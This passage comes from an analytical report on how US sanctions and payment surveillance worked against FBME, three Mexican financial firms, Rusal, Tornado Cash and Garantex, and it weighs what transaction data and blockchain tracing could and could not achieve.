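| Cyprus's financial crisis of 2013 inflated the number of reports | The conclusions rested on activity from 2006 to 2014, most of it before the crisis | Sufficient, though some of FinCEN's other replies on this point were vague or missed it |
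| FinCEN offered no comparison with similar banks | Other facts set FBME apart, and a published benchmark could become a target for launderers | A policy judgment for the agency to make |

The objection about the crisis was serious. Cyprus had limited how much depositors could withdraw each day, so ordinary customers repeatedly took out the maximum. To a bank abroad, this might look like "structuring", or splitting up a large sum to avoid attention. FBME's suspicious transfers averaged about $137 million a year from 2006 to 2013, then rose to $387 million the following year. The crisis might explain some of that increase, but it cannot explain the earlier $875 million.

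FBME's percentages imply that it made about 820,000 transfers in the earlier period, worth around $108 billion. Whether 0.55% is a low share depends on what is normal for a similar bank, which FinCEN never published. FinCEN's worry that publishing it would give launderers a target is reasonable, but the agency could already show secret material to the judge alone and could have provided a comparison that way.

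Cooper was deciding whether FinCEN had given a reasoned response, which is much easier to show than that its statistics were right. *Bank Loses Stay Court Judgment Upholding Broad FinCEN Discretion* (2017) concludes that, under this reasoning, selected totals may be enough without any comparison to other banks. Still, the judge had also read the classified record and found in 2015 that the evidence as a whole supported FinCEN's conclusion, and few designations get this much outside scrutiny.

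It is hard to tell how much the reports influenced the original decision. In 2016 Cooper called the totals "important cornerstones" of FinCEN's analysis. A few months later FinCEN said its analysis of the reports "simply affirmed" concerns it already had. By then FBME had challenged the totals in court, so FinCEN had good reason to play them down.

The procedure gave FBME a real but limited chance to reply. In August 2015, the day before the first version of the rule was to take effect, the judge suspended it because FinCEN had withheld unclassified evidence and had not explained why it rejected milder conditions. FBME later tried to identify the customer that was the alleged Syrian front, and asked FinCEN whether it had the right one. FinCEN would not answer during the comment period, then stated in the next version of the rule that FBME had picked the wrong customer. The judge understood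 the bank's frustration but found no legal error.

The injunction did not restore FBME's business. Its American correspondents had left after the 2014 notice, and other banks had suspended its dollar accounts, which held about $800 million. The government argued in 2015 that an injunction would have no practical effect because FBME already could not do business in dollars. Cooper counted this against the government, reasoning that a delay could then do little harm to the public.

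The final rule still had some effect of its own. FBME's lawyer testified that Commerzbank, a German bank holding more than $132 million for FBME, intended to close all of FBME's accounts, including those in other currencies, if the rule took effect. When Cooper lifted the hold in April 2017, FBME could not show that the rule would cause it irreparable harm. Tanzania's central bank closed FBME the following month.

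### Three Mexican firms and the faster law

On 25 June 2025 FinCEN used the fentanyl law for the first time, against two banks, CIBanco and Intercam, and a brokerage, Vector. CIBanco had about $7 billion in assets and Intercam about $4 billion, and together they held less than 1.5% of Mexican bank assets. Vector managed nearly $11 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Orders New Banking Restrictions Against 3 Mexican Financial Institutions* (2025).

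FinCEN's order against CIBanco, *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting Certain Transmittals of Funds Involving CIBanco S.A*, identifies specific groups of transfers, as does its order against Intercam. In much of the reasoning, FinCEN starts with a company it has linked to drugs or the precursor chemicals used to make them, finds that company's payments at the bank, and infers that the payments "likely facilitated" opioid trafficking. The table gives some of the main examples, with those for Vector taken from McDermott's *FinCEN bars transfers with three Mexico financial firms*.

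| Firm | Payments or account | Link to drugs |
|---|---|---|
| CIBanco | More than 150 transfers, over $100 million, between a Mexican company and industrial firms abroad, 2022–2024 | In 2019 a cartel's broker had arranged an order of one chemical for the Mexican company |
| CIBanco | More than 30 transfers, over $2.1 million, to three Chinese companies, 2020–2024 | The three had shipped precursors to Mexico for illicit purposes |
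| CIBanco | An account opened in 2023, purportedly to launder $10 million | An employee knowingly helped to set it up for a member of the Gulf Cartel |
| Intercam | More than 25 transfers, over $700,000, received by a Mexican company, 2023–2024 | Since 2022 authorities had seized over 300 tons of precursors on their way to the company |
| Intercam | 206 transfers, about $3.1 million, from two people in California, 2021–2024 | The pair had made 1,058 cash deposits at ATMs, which FinCEN considered typical of cartel money laundering |
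| Vector | About $2 million sent from the US to Mexico, 2013–2021 | The sender worked for the Sinaloa Cartel |

The largest figure, $100 million, is one of the most weakly linked to drug trafficking. FinCEN does not trace any of it to a shipment of precursors, and the chemical order that made the company suspicious came three years before the payments FinCEN lists. The Californian deposits are stronger evidence. They averaged about $3,800 each, well below the $10,000 at which American banks must report cash, and it is hard to think of an ordinary reason for making more than a thousand of them.

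Payment records of this kind are better evidence that a customer is suspicious than that the bank knew. FinCEN's most damaging claims about what the banks knew are that a CIBanco employee helped a cartel member and that Intercam executives met suspected cartel members in late 2022 to discuss laundering schemes. Those claims probably came from informants or investigators. FinCEN acknowledged that it had not independently examined either bank's controls against money laundering. It did know that Mexico's regulator had fined Intercam for 14 offences between 2013 and 2017 and that several American institutions had already dropped Intercam as a customer.

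For Intercam, FinCEN provided something like the comparison it had refused to give FBME. It analysed references to Mexican banks and brokerages in non-public information from 2022 to 2024, weighted them by each institution's assets, and found that Intercam ranked first. FinCEN did not publish the scores, so the comparison gave launderers no threshold to stay under. But a bank that specialises in foreign payments would tend to rank high on this measure even with good controls, because it handles many transfers for its size. A count weighted by the number of international payments would have been fairer.

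These orders are also close to grade (a), since FinCEN published the transfers as part of its reasons. It did not say who reported them. CIBanco and Intercam each had at least two American correspondent banks, so suspicious activity reports are a likely source.

Mexico's finance ministry objected the same day. It said it had asked the US Treasury for proof, and that the only details it could check concerned transfers to legally registered Chinese companies. President Claudia Sheinbaum said Mexico would act if it received evidence. The ministry's objection is strongest on the transfers to China, since many Mexican companies pay Chinese suppliers for lawful goods. It is weaker on the alleged meetings and the cash deposits in California, although Mexico could not verify those from the published orders either.

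Mexico's regulator took over management of all three firms within days anyway. Willkie's lawyers had expected American institutions to start cutting ties with the firms at once, and perhaps to go further than the orders required. The ban was originally due to take effect on 21 July. FinCEN (2025) postponed it to 4 September, and in August FinCEN (2025) postponed it again, to 20 October.

The extra time allowed a more orderly end but did not save the firms. Kapital, a Mexican financial group, agreed in August to buy Intercam's business, and Finamex, another brokerage, agreed to take over Vector's. Mexican authorities revoked CIBanco's licence in October, shortly before the ban was due to take effect, and began to liquidate it.

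### How much of the harm came from the orders?

In all three cases, the worst of the damage came before any ban took effect. About 19 months passed between the finding and the ban for Banco Delta Asia, and almost 33 for FBME. The Mexican firms were originally given 26 days, which the postponements extended to nearly four months.

Some banks withdrew early because they expected a ban. A correspondent that thinks it will have to close an account next year has little reason to keep taking risks with it now, so this part of the harm depends on FinCEN's power to deny access. Other reactions went further than any ban would have required. Banks outside the US dropped North Korean customers who had never dealt with Banco Delta Asia, and Commerzbank was prepared to close accounts in currencies that FinCEN does not control. Some depositors in Macau may have believed the accusations, or feared that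 other depositors would.

The right to reply therefore protected the targets less than the length of the procedures suggests. FBME filed seven sets of comments in the first round alone, won an injunction and made FinCEN explain its statistics, but it could not make other banks deal with it again. The owners of Banca Privada d'Andorra, another bank that FinCEN named under section 311, had less success. Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Challenge to FinCEN Section 311 Finding* concludes from their case that foreign regulators can do devastating harm after a finding, even before a final rule. The Mexican firms had no formal chance to comment before FinCEN issued its orders. They lost a real protection, but a comment period that starts after a public accusation would probably not have kept them in business.

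Transaction data seems to have helped FinCEN choose FBME and the Mexican firms, and make accusations specific enough for other banks to take seriously. It may have added much less to the damage, since depositors and correspondent banks fled Banco Delta Asia because of a notice that relied heavily on unnamed sources. If so, good data would matter mainly because it makes FinCEN less likely to ruin the wrong bank.

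Closing a bank also does not remove the customers who made it a target. The same suspected shipment from late 2019 appears in both the CIBanco and Intercam orders, apparently because one Mexican company banked with both. FinCEN argued that lawful customers could easily move to other Mexican banks with American correspondents. A company buying precursors under cover of ordinary trade could try to do the same.

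## Denial with a poor view of the consequences: Rusal in 2018

When OFAC listed Rusal, the largest aluminium producer outside China, on 6 April 2018, Rusal's customers had fewer options than the lawful customers of CIBanco, who could look for another Mexican bank. Rusal stopped deliveries to smelters in France and Germany, an Irish refinery warned that it might close, and after 17 days OFAC began to back down. OFAC could make most of the world stop trading with Rusal, but it seems to have known too little about who depended on the company.

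### How Rusal came to be listed

OFAC's announcement covered seven Russian businessmen whom it called oligarchs, 12 of their companies and 17 senior officials. One of the seven, Oleg Deripaska, owned about 70% of En+, a metals and power group that held 48% of Rusal. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities in Response to Worldwide Malign Activity* gives two grounds for listing Deripaska: acting for a senior Russian official, and operating in Russia's energy sector. OFAC listed Rusal because En+ owned or controlled it, which officials could establish from an ownership chart.

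The published evidence against Deripaska did not require payment records either. *US evidentiary memorandum in Deripaska sanctions challenge* (Lester, 2019) says the evidence included newspaper articles, a diplomatic passport, work for the World Economic Forum, and En+'s websites and prospectus. OFAC also gave Deripaska an unclassified summary, described in *Deripaska v. Yellen* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). The summary alleges that he "reportedly" laundered money for Vladimir Putin, and that in 2011 Deripaska's business served as cover for a transfer of funds to Putin.

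Payment records might have supported those allegations, but most of OFAC's reasons are classified, so the link to hub surveillance is only an inference, grade (c). Deripaska called the memorandum "poorly researched" and based on hearsay (The Moscow Times, *Deripaska Slams U.S. Treasury Memo Accusing Him of Playing Politics*, 2019). The district judge reviewed the classified record and upheld the listing, and the D.C. Circuit (2022) agreed. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions* (2026) describes a more recent Russian case in which outsiders can also learn little from the public opinions except that the secret evidence was adequate.

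### Seventeen days in April

OFAC issued two temporary licences with the listings to limit the disruption to Americans and allies. One allowed existing contracts to continue or wind down until 5 June, and the other gave investors until 7 May to sell their shares and debt. But the first licence required any payment for a listed company's benefit to go into a blocked account, as the Treasury Office of Inspector General explains. So an American buyer could lawfully take delivery of Rusal's metal, but Rusal could not spend the payment.

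The announcement came on a Friday. On the Monday, Rusal lost half its market value and told customers to stop paying, in case US banks seized the dollars, according to Spiegelberger (2019), who headed a department at Rusal until the day of the listing. Other businesses then withdrew:

- Ivan Glasenberg, chief executive of the commodities trader Glencore, left Rusal's board on the Tuesday. Glencore said it was reviewing its Rusal contracts, as Fastmarkets' *Tight market, higher premiums expected in European aluminium market after US sanctions* reported.
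- Euroclear, a Belgian clearing house, stopped settling trades in En+ securities, according to a source in The Moscow Times' *Rusal's Deripaska Scrambles to Soften Russia Sanctions Blow*.
- S&P Global Platts (2018), whose price assessments serve as a reference for the metals trade, announced on 19 April that they excluded sanctioned material.
- The London Metal Exchange restricted Rusal's metal, and Argus reported its readmission only in January 2019.

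Aluminium cost $1,967 a tonne in London before the announcement, according to Mining Journal's *The pullback … gives the aluminium market much-needed breathing space*. By 19 April the three-month price had risen 22%, as Bloomberg's *Mnuchin Says Russian Oligarchs Sanctions Had Impact U.S. Wanted* reported, and it peaked at about $2,700. The premium American factories paid for billet, the cast logs they make into frames and pipes, rose 33% in a week.

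The worst disruption was in alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Trade in it had almost stopped, according to Malay Mail (2018). The World's *How a Russian aluminum giant escaped the noose of US sanctions* (2018), a Reuters reconstruction, explains how the disruption reached European factories. Rusal owned a refinery at Aughinish in Ireland, which supplied Rio Tinto's smelter at Dunkirk, the largest aluminium plant in Europe. Rusal suspended those deliveries because it feared the US would seize the payments. It also stopped supplying Trimet, a German firm with a smelter in the French Alps and three plants in Germany. On 13 April, managers at Aughinish told Irish officials that the refinery could shut down.

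### The retreat and the delisting

On 23 April OFAC gave companies until 23 October to wind down their business with Rusal. It also said foreign firms would not face sanctions for doing so and need not pay into blocked accounts. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin added that the sanctions might end. Aluminium fell more than 7.5% that day to $2,297, its biggest one-day drop since 2010, according to *After Weeks of Chaos, U.S. Throws Aluminum Industry Lifeline* (Farchy and Fedorinova, 2018).

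Listed companies in the United States, such as Rusal's American subsidiaries, also could not access the money they needed for activities that OFAC had already permitted. On 1 May OFAC issued a new licence that let their banks release it. OFAC later moved the October deadline to 12 November and then to 7 January.

Meanwhile Greg Barker, a former British energy minister who chaired En+, negotiated the companies' removal from the list. The U.S. Treasury Department (2018) set out the terms in a letter to Congress that December. Deripaska's share of En+ would fall to 44.95%, he could vote no more than 35% of the company's shares, and any dividends would go into a blocked account. Eight of En+'s 12 directors would be independent of him. A Senate resolution against the deal got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. OFAC lifted the sanctions on Rusal and En+ on 27 January 2019, according to International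 Trade Insights' *OFAC Lifts Sanctions on En+, Rusal, EuroSibEnergo* (2019), but kept Deripaska on the list. By then aluminium was below $1,900 a tonne.

The deal also required En+ and Rusal to supply monthly certificates of compliance, board minutes and audits to the OFAC office that prepares new designations. An early audit checked the phone and email records of some executives and directors for continuing contact with Deripaska, according to a source in The Moscow Times' *U.S.-Hired Firm Audits Russia's Rusal for Compliance With Sanctions Deal* (2019). As at Banco Delta Asia, denial made the target easier to watch, but this time the target agreed to be watched in exchange for regaining access.

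Opinions differ on whether this was a success. The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* calls it something of a draw, because Deripaska lost money but kept a large stake. Spiegelberger argues that it did nothing to change Putin's behaviour, which was the purpose of the law behind the sanctions.

### What did the Treasury know beforehand?

The Treasury knew that Rusal was large, since it stated in its press release that the company produced 7% of the world's aluminium. Spiegelberger concludes that policymakers either had no idea of the turmoil they would cause or knew of the risk and ignored it. They may instead have expected a price shock without knowing how it would spread.

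Mnuchin's statements are the main evidence that officials foresaw the harm and accepted it. On 19 April he said that the sanctions had the "necessary impact". He later said repeatedly that the impact, however large, was expected, according to Engineering News' *Trump sanction hammer tested as US retreats from Rusal penalty*. OFAC's procedure also requires some forethought, since officials rate each target's likely impact, discuss unintended consequences with other agencies and plan how to limit them. The Inspector General's audit included the Rusal listing, but the auditors were checking whether officials had followed procedure and did not publish the impact rating. In January 2019, Mnuchin briefed House committee chairs on the delisting in a classified session, according to Axios' *Congress can improve sanctions policy, but Rusal is a poor target* (2019).

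OFAC's own corrections suggest that some of the consequences surprised the Treasury. Mnuchin said afterwards that nothing had, but he had an obvious reason to say so. The licences of 6 April were supposed to limit the disruption but failed because sellers could not use the money they earned. OFAC could have avoided at least part of that problem from the start without giving Deripaska any cash. In its December letter, OFAC said that the collateral consequences were "not the primary aim", and that without relief, Rusal subsidiaries in five countries, including Ireland, Sweden and the US, would have faced imminent closure.

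John Smith, OFAC's director when it listed Rusal, defended the approach by saying that officials could impose powerful sanctions with confidence because they could soften the effects "as additional information comes in". Relying on later corrections is reasonable when the harm is easy to reverse, but riskier when a factory may close. His defence also implies that some of the important information arrives only after sanctions are imposed.

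The Treasury may instead have begun with a severe threat so that it could trade relief for Deripaska's loss of control. The eventual deal fits this explanation well. Mnuchin said on 30 April that the aim had never been to put Rusal out of business, according to Bloomberg's *Mnuchin Says U.S. Isn't Looking to Put Rusal Out of Business*. But threatening allied countries' factories was a poor way to pressure Deripaska, because it led their governments to lobby for relief that Rusal also wanted.

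Politics played a part in the retreat. France, Germany, Ireland and Italy lobbied Washington, as did Rio Tinto and Boeing. *Two Capitals, One Russian Oligarch* (Higgins and Vogel, 2018) reports that Barker also campaigned in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) pointed out that the first autumn extension moved the deadline from just before the US midterm elections to just after them. That may explain the autumn timetable, but it does little to explain the April decision, which came more than six months before the vote.

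The lobbying in April is hard to separate from the information it carried. When Ireland's foreign ministry complained to Mnuchin, it was also telling him that Aughinish might close. European governments had no chance to raise such problems in advance, according to officials and industry sources who spoke to Reuters. The State Department's sanctions coordinator, who used to consult them, had retired the year before, and a hiring freeze had left the post empty. The Aluminum Association, a US trade body, gave the administration market data only after the listing. Its figures showed that Russia supplied 12% of American demand for primary aluminium. The government could have worked out that share from its own import statistics, but not how much alumina Dunkirk had in store.

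The Treasury most likely expected higher prices but did not foresee that its payment rules would stop alumina from reaching Europe. The rating in the target matrix could settle the question. If OFAC rated the impact "high" and described the risk to European smelters, that would show the Treasury had foreseen the disruption.

### Finding a target and predicting the damage

Better payment surveillance would probably not have prevented the mistake. Dollar payments for alumina pass through New York, so records there could have shown how much and how often a smelter was paying Rusal, but not whether the smelter had another supplier.

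The size of a payment is also a poor guide to how much the buyer depends on the seller. Rusal supplied soda to Norilsk Nickel, the world's biggest producer of palladium, which carmakers need for catalytic converters. An industry source said carmakers worried that the sanctions might interrupt their palladium supply. An analyst ranking Rusal's customers by value could easily have overlooked the soda. Glencore was a far more prominent business partner, but said its Rusal contracts were not "financially material".

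The table sets out what officials would have wanted to know about Rusal, and its answers are judgements based on how the case unfolded.

| Question | Would payment records help? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Does Deripaska control Rusal? | A little | Share registers, board appointments |
| Who buys from Rusal? | Yes, for payments that pass through US banks | Customs and shipping records |
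| Could Dunkirk get alumina elsewhere? | Hardly | The smelter, rival refineries |
| How long would its stocks last? | No | The smelter |
| Would traders and banks withdraw before they had to? | No | Past cases, the firms themselves |

Officials therefore need different information to predict the damage from sanctions than to find a target. They can identify a target from its conduct, owners and partners, and the law requires only "reason to believe". To predict side effects, they need to know what alternatives each customer has, how long it can wait, and how it will react to a legal risk it may not understand. More data about the target does little to answer those questions. Payment records can show officials which customers to ask, but even a simulation that removed Rusal from the whole payment network would be misleading without facts about substitutes.

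Rusal's advisers had the facts about its customers but still guessed wrong about how the US would act. According to one person close to the company, they prepared poorly for the toughest sanctions partly because they believed the US would not want to disrupt the aluminium market. They may have assumed that the Treasury understood the market as well as they did.

US agencies had paid more attention to the effects of sanctions on targets than on others. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Treasury and the State Department both analysed what sanctions did to target countries. It describes only the Commerce Department as assessing in advance how some sanctions would also affect others.

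Asking customers carries a risk, because a question to Rio Tinto about its alumina might have warned Rusal and given Deripaska time to move money. Spiegelberger proposes announcing such sanctions openly, with a grace period long enough for foreign customers to find other suppliers. That would also warn the target, but a producer cannot move mines and smelters as easily as an individual can empty a bank account. With a grace period, the Treasury could also have watched which customers failed to find other suppliers while it still had time to change the plan. OFAC in effect granted a grace period on 23 April, but shipments had already stopped.

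## Visible transactions that could not be stopped: Tornado Cash and Garantex

With Rusal, OFAC could stop trade that it understood poorly. Officials who deal with cryptocurrency can often see payments in detail but have no way to stop them. Bitcoin and Ethereum record payments on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many independent computers keep in step. Without a subpoena, anyone can look up a payment's amount and the two addresses involved, which work rather like account numbers. But there may be no equivalent of a New York bank that a government can order to refuse the payment.

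In 2022, OFAC sanctioned two cryptocurrency services that it could watch much more easily than it could stop. Garantex, a Russian exchange where customers bought and sold cryptocurrency, kept operating for almost three years afterward. Tornado Cash was a set of programs that nobody, including its developers, could switch off.

### Working out who owns an address

An address is a string of characters with no name attached, and one person can create thousands. To find out who is paying whom, analysts first group the addresses that seem to have the same owner.

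Suppose someone holds 0.3142 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and pays a shop 0.7. The payment needs money from both addresses, so the payer must sign it with the keys to both. Bitcoin's rules also make the payer spend both holdings completely, so the remaining 0.1142 goes to a new address, C, as change (ignoring the fee). Under the co-spend rule, an analyst would infer that A and B have the same owner because one transaction spent from both. C probably also belongs to that owner, since people tend to pay round sums and 0.1142 is not one. If the owner later spends from C and a fourth address, D, in one transaction, D joins the group. The analyst then needs a name for only one of the four addresses to identify the owner. FinIntegrity lists court documents, data leaks and information from exchanges among the sources of names in the US prosecution of Bitcoin Fog, a service for hiding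 the origin of bitcoins.

Rules for spotting change vary widely in accuracy. In tests reported in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021), a round-number rule found 46.7% of the change, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. A rule based on the number of outputs in a transaction found 28.3%, with a false positive rate of 12.9%.

One wrong link can merge the address groups of two unrelated people, and later links then spread the mistake. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) began with about 8,000 addresses linked to criminal groups. The co-spend rule alone produced address groups with an average of 19.5 addresses. Adding a change rule raised the average to 2.2 million, but the median was only 2, so a few enormous false groups must account for the difference.

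The co-spend rule can also fail because companies may hold many customers' keys and some people deliberately combine their payments with those of strangers. It does not work on Ethereum, where a payment normally comes from a single address, so analysts there rely more on timing, fees, reused addresses and outside records.

In the best public test of a commercial tracing tool, *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared attributions by Chainalysis, the largest tracing company, with the true records of three criminal services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5% of the attributions were false positives, but Chainalysis found 95% of one service's addresses and only 25% of another's. A bank or exchange that relied on such a list would rarely block someone unconnected to the target, but it might let through most of the target's payments.

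MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026) objects that tracing companies already knew about these three services when they built their tools. The researchers ran the co-spend rule on transactions from ten Tornado Cash pools, converted into Bitcoin's format. The rule wrongly included at least 7% of outside addresses in every pool, and in four pools its false-positive and false-negative rates both exceeded 50%. The researchers, who had also contributed to a court brief against the tools, admit that the test was harsh because they knew the rule's assumptions did not hold for Tornado Cash. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary cases, but the objection about the three seized services is a good one, since investigators mostly need the tools for services that nobody has seized yet.

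The judge in the Bitcoin Fog case admitted tracing evidence in February 2024 and called the software "if anything, conservative" (Fortune, 2024). The operator appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May 2026 (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial*). Even disputed tracing could meet OFAC's lower standard of proof.

### A mixer without an operator

Tornado Cash, which OFAC listed on 8 August 2022, is a mixer, a tool that hides the link between the sender and recipient of a payment. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues explain how it works in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool. Later the user proves mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which, and the pool pays 1 ether to a new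 address. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal. Careless users, such as those who withdraw immediately or reuse an address, are easier to identify.

Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* reports that the Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Anyone could have followed money from a known theft into Tornado Cash's pools, so this is at least grade (b) evidence that blockchain data informed the decision to sanction it.

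The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. The developers gave up their power to change them in 2020, so OFAC could affect Tornado Cash only through the people and companies around it. The table shows how each group responded, according to Brownworth and colleagues.

| Party | What it could refuse | What happened after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash's developers | Nothing, since they no longer controlled the pools | The pools kept working |
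| Operators of the main websites | Easy access to the pools | The sites went offline |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Transfers involving the listed addresses | Some exchanges blocked them |
| Builders, who assemble payments into blocks | Any payment, though another builder could include it | Some refused, but the share of blocks with Tornado Cash payments generally rose |
| Proposers, who choose the next block for the ledger | Blocks from builders known to accept such payments | Some took only blocks without them |
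| Node operators, who keep copies of the ledger | In principle, a whole block | They do not seem to have tried |

Bank C in New York could stop the Belgian buyer's payment by itself, but a builder who refuses a payment on Ethereum usually only delays it. Brownworth and colleagues cite earlier research that put the delay at seconds. Still, 12 builders assembled about 79% of the blocks in their sample. After a district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began to refuse Tornado Cash payments, and two others then produced more than half of the blocks that still contained them. Something close to a hub was forming, which Ethereum's designers had tried to avoid. The builders who continued to include Tornado Cash payments do not seem to have done so for money, since blocks with those payments earned lower fees than the others.

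### How much did people stop using it?

Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell 74%, from 1,184 before the listing to 307 in the period up to December 2023. Chainalysis found that the value flowing in fell 68% in the first 30 days, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found a fall of more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains.

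The 90% figure is probably too high for Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues report more than 3,800 deposits a week there before the sanctions. At that rate, users would have made over 500,000 deposits between January 2020 and August 2022, but the researchers' own total up to June 2025 is about 202,000. They may have used a peak as the baseline. A fall of roughly three-quarters fits the totals much better.

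Cristodaro and colleagues also report that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months, whereas Brownworth and colleagues found that all but the largest pool held more than before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues' counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that the pools still held about 148,000 ether in June 2025, down from just over 200,000 at their peak. Most of the money had therefore stayed or come back. A mixer needs a large pool to hide its users, so Tornado Cash remained useful to anyone willing to take the legal risk.

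According to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether into Tornado Cash between 9 August and 1 October 2022, when its official websites were no longer available. The average was almost $130,000 per address, which suggests that many of those who kept using it had large sums to hide or protect.

None of these studies can show how much crime the listing prevented. There was no similar mixer without sanctions for comparison, and researchers could not see where former users went. The 60 days before the listing were also unusual, because a single theft, from a service called Harmony Bridge, supplied 65.7% of the stolen money that entered the mixer. Inflows might have fallen anyway once the thieves had finished depositing that money.

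### The appeal court and the delisting

Six users of Tornado Cash sued OFAC and lost in the district court, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. TREA*. The sanctions law lets OFAC block property, and the court held that smart contracts nobody can change are not property, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The district court had compared the contracts to vending machines, but according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals judges replied that a vending machine has an owner.

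The ruling covered only the contracts that could not be changed. Tornado Cash also had contracts that could be changed, but the users had not sued over those, according to Morgan Lewis (2024). OFAC might have kept part of the listing, but the Treasury did not appeal and removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025. It cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025).

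Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear rebound in use by June 2025, but that was only three months after the listing was cancelled, and US prosecutors were still pursuing one of the developers. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) reported that use had already begun to rise while the sanctions were in force. The listing seems to have worked mainly by frightening users and the companies that served them, and cancelling it did not quickly reassure them. The banks that had abandoned FBME also stayed away when a court suspended the rule against it.

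### Garantex after its listing

OFAC listed Garantex on 5 April 2022. Unlike Tornado Cash, Garantex had managers, servers and customer balances, so a government had more to seize. The legal ground was that Garantex operated in Russia's financial sector, according to Willkie's *United States designates Garantex for enabling cybercriminals* (2025), which officials could establish without tracing payments. But OFAC also attributed more than $100 million of Garantex's transactions to ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals, a total it could hardly have produced without tracing. This evidence is close to grade (a).

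Garantex had what Crystal Intelligence, a tracing company, calls an "initial wobble" and then carried on. It processed at least $96 billion between April 2019 and March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*. Elliptic, another tracing company, estimates that more than $60 billion of this came after the sanctions. These figures suggest an average of about $1 billion a month before the sanctions and $1.7 billion a month afterwards. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different organisations and Garantex was a new business in 2019, but it rules out a collapse like that of Tornado Cash.

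According to Chainalysis, users outside US jurisdiction had almost no reason to leave Garantex because Russia did not enforce American sanctions. Western sanctions on Russian banks may also have sent the exchange new customers.

American companies had to refuse Garantex's payments, which meant recognising them first. Garantex began changing its main wallets (the addresses from which it paid customers) every quarter, then every week and finally every day, according to Crystal Intelligence. A company that screened payments against last week's addresses would miss those made from today's. Elliptic had to develop new rules to keep identifying the wallets. The ledger stayed public throughout, but identifying Garantex's transactions in it took more and more work.

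### Tether's freeze in March 2025

Much of the trade around Garantex used stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. Wiltse (2025), a thesis on the exchange, found that after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Garantex and its brokers used stablecoins to route 82% of the cryptocurrency of the sanctioned parties in the study. The company that issues a stablecoin can usually block an address, which leaves the holder with tokens they cannot move. This makes the issuer a hub for the stablecoin, even on a blockchain with no central operator.

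On 5 March 2025, Garantex told users that it was suspending all services, including withdrawals, because Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles, according to Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025). The next day the US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's web domains. German and Finnish police seized its servers in the same operation, and US prosecutors published charges against two of its administrators. Indian police arrested one of them, Aleksej Besciokov, a few days later.

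Garantex stopped serving customers before the domain seizures and the arrest, and this order of events is useful evidence. Estimates of the frozen sum range from $23 million, in a statement by Tether (2025), to $28 million. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of an average month's business, but an exchange that cannot pay withdrawals may quickly lose its customers. Garantex also had to expect that Tether would block its next wallets.

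Officials could read the ledger both before and after Tether froze Garantex's tokens, so the comparison supports the view that watching payments achieves little until someone can block them. But the comparison has flaws. Tether acted to help the Secret Service, so the freeze was part of the police operation, and Garantex may have guessed that more was coming. The EU had imposed its own sanctions the week before. American investigators also had information beyond the ledger, because they had earlier obtained copies of Garantex's servers, including its customer and accounting databases.

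Tether had the technical means to block addresses before 2025. It may have lacked a request from the authorities, the willingness to act, or an up-to-date list of wallets. If it lacked the list, the case is stronger evidence that the two powers work better together, because freezing a wallet is useless once the exchange has moved its money elsewhere. The Justice Department thanked both Tether and Elliptic for their help, which fits this explanation but does not show that Elliptic supplied the addresses that Tether blocked.

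The freeze also covered only Tether's own token. Garantex held bitcoin, ether and other tokens too. Global Ledger, a Swiss tracing company, found about $15 million still moving afterwards. On the day of the seizure, one Garantex wallet gathered 3,256 ether, then sent almost all of it to Tornado Cash, according to Global Ledger. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list 15 days later.

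### Grinex and the next round

A replacement called Grinex appeared soon after the seizure. It distributed A7A5 to customers, a rouble stablecoin that was connected with the Russian payments network A7 and unlikely to be frozen at American request. OFAC listed Grinex on 14 August 2025, just over five months after Garantex closed. It listed Garantex again in the same action, along with three executives and six associated companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan (Mayer Brown, 2025).

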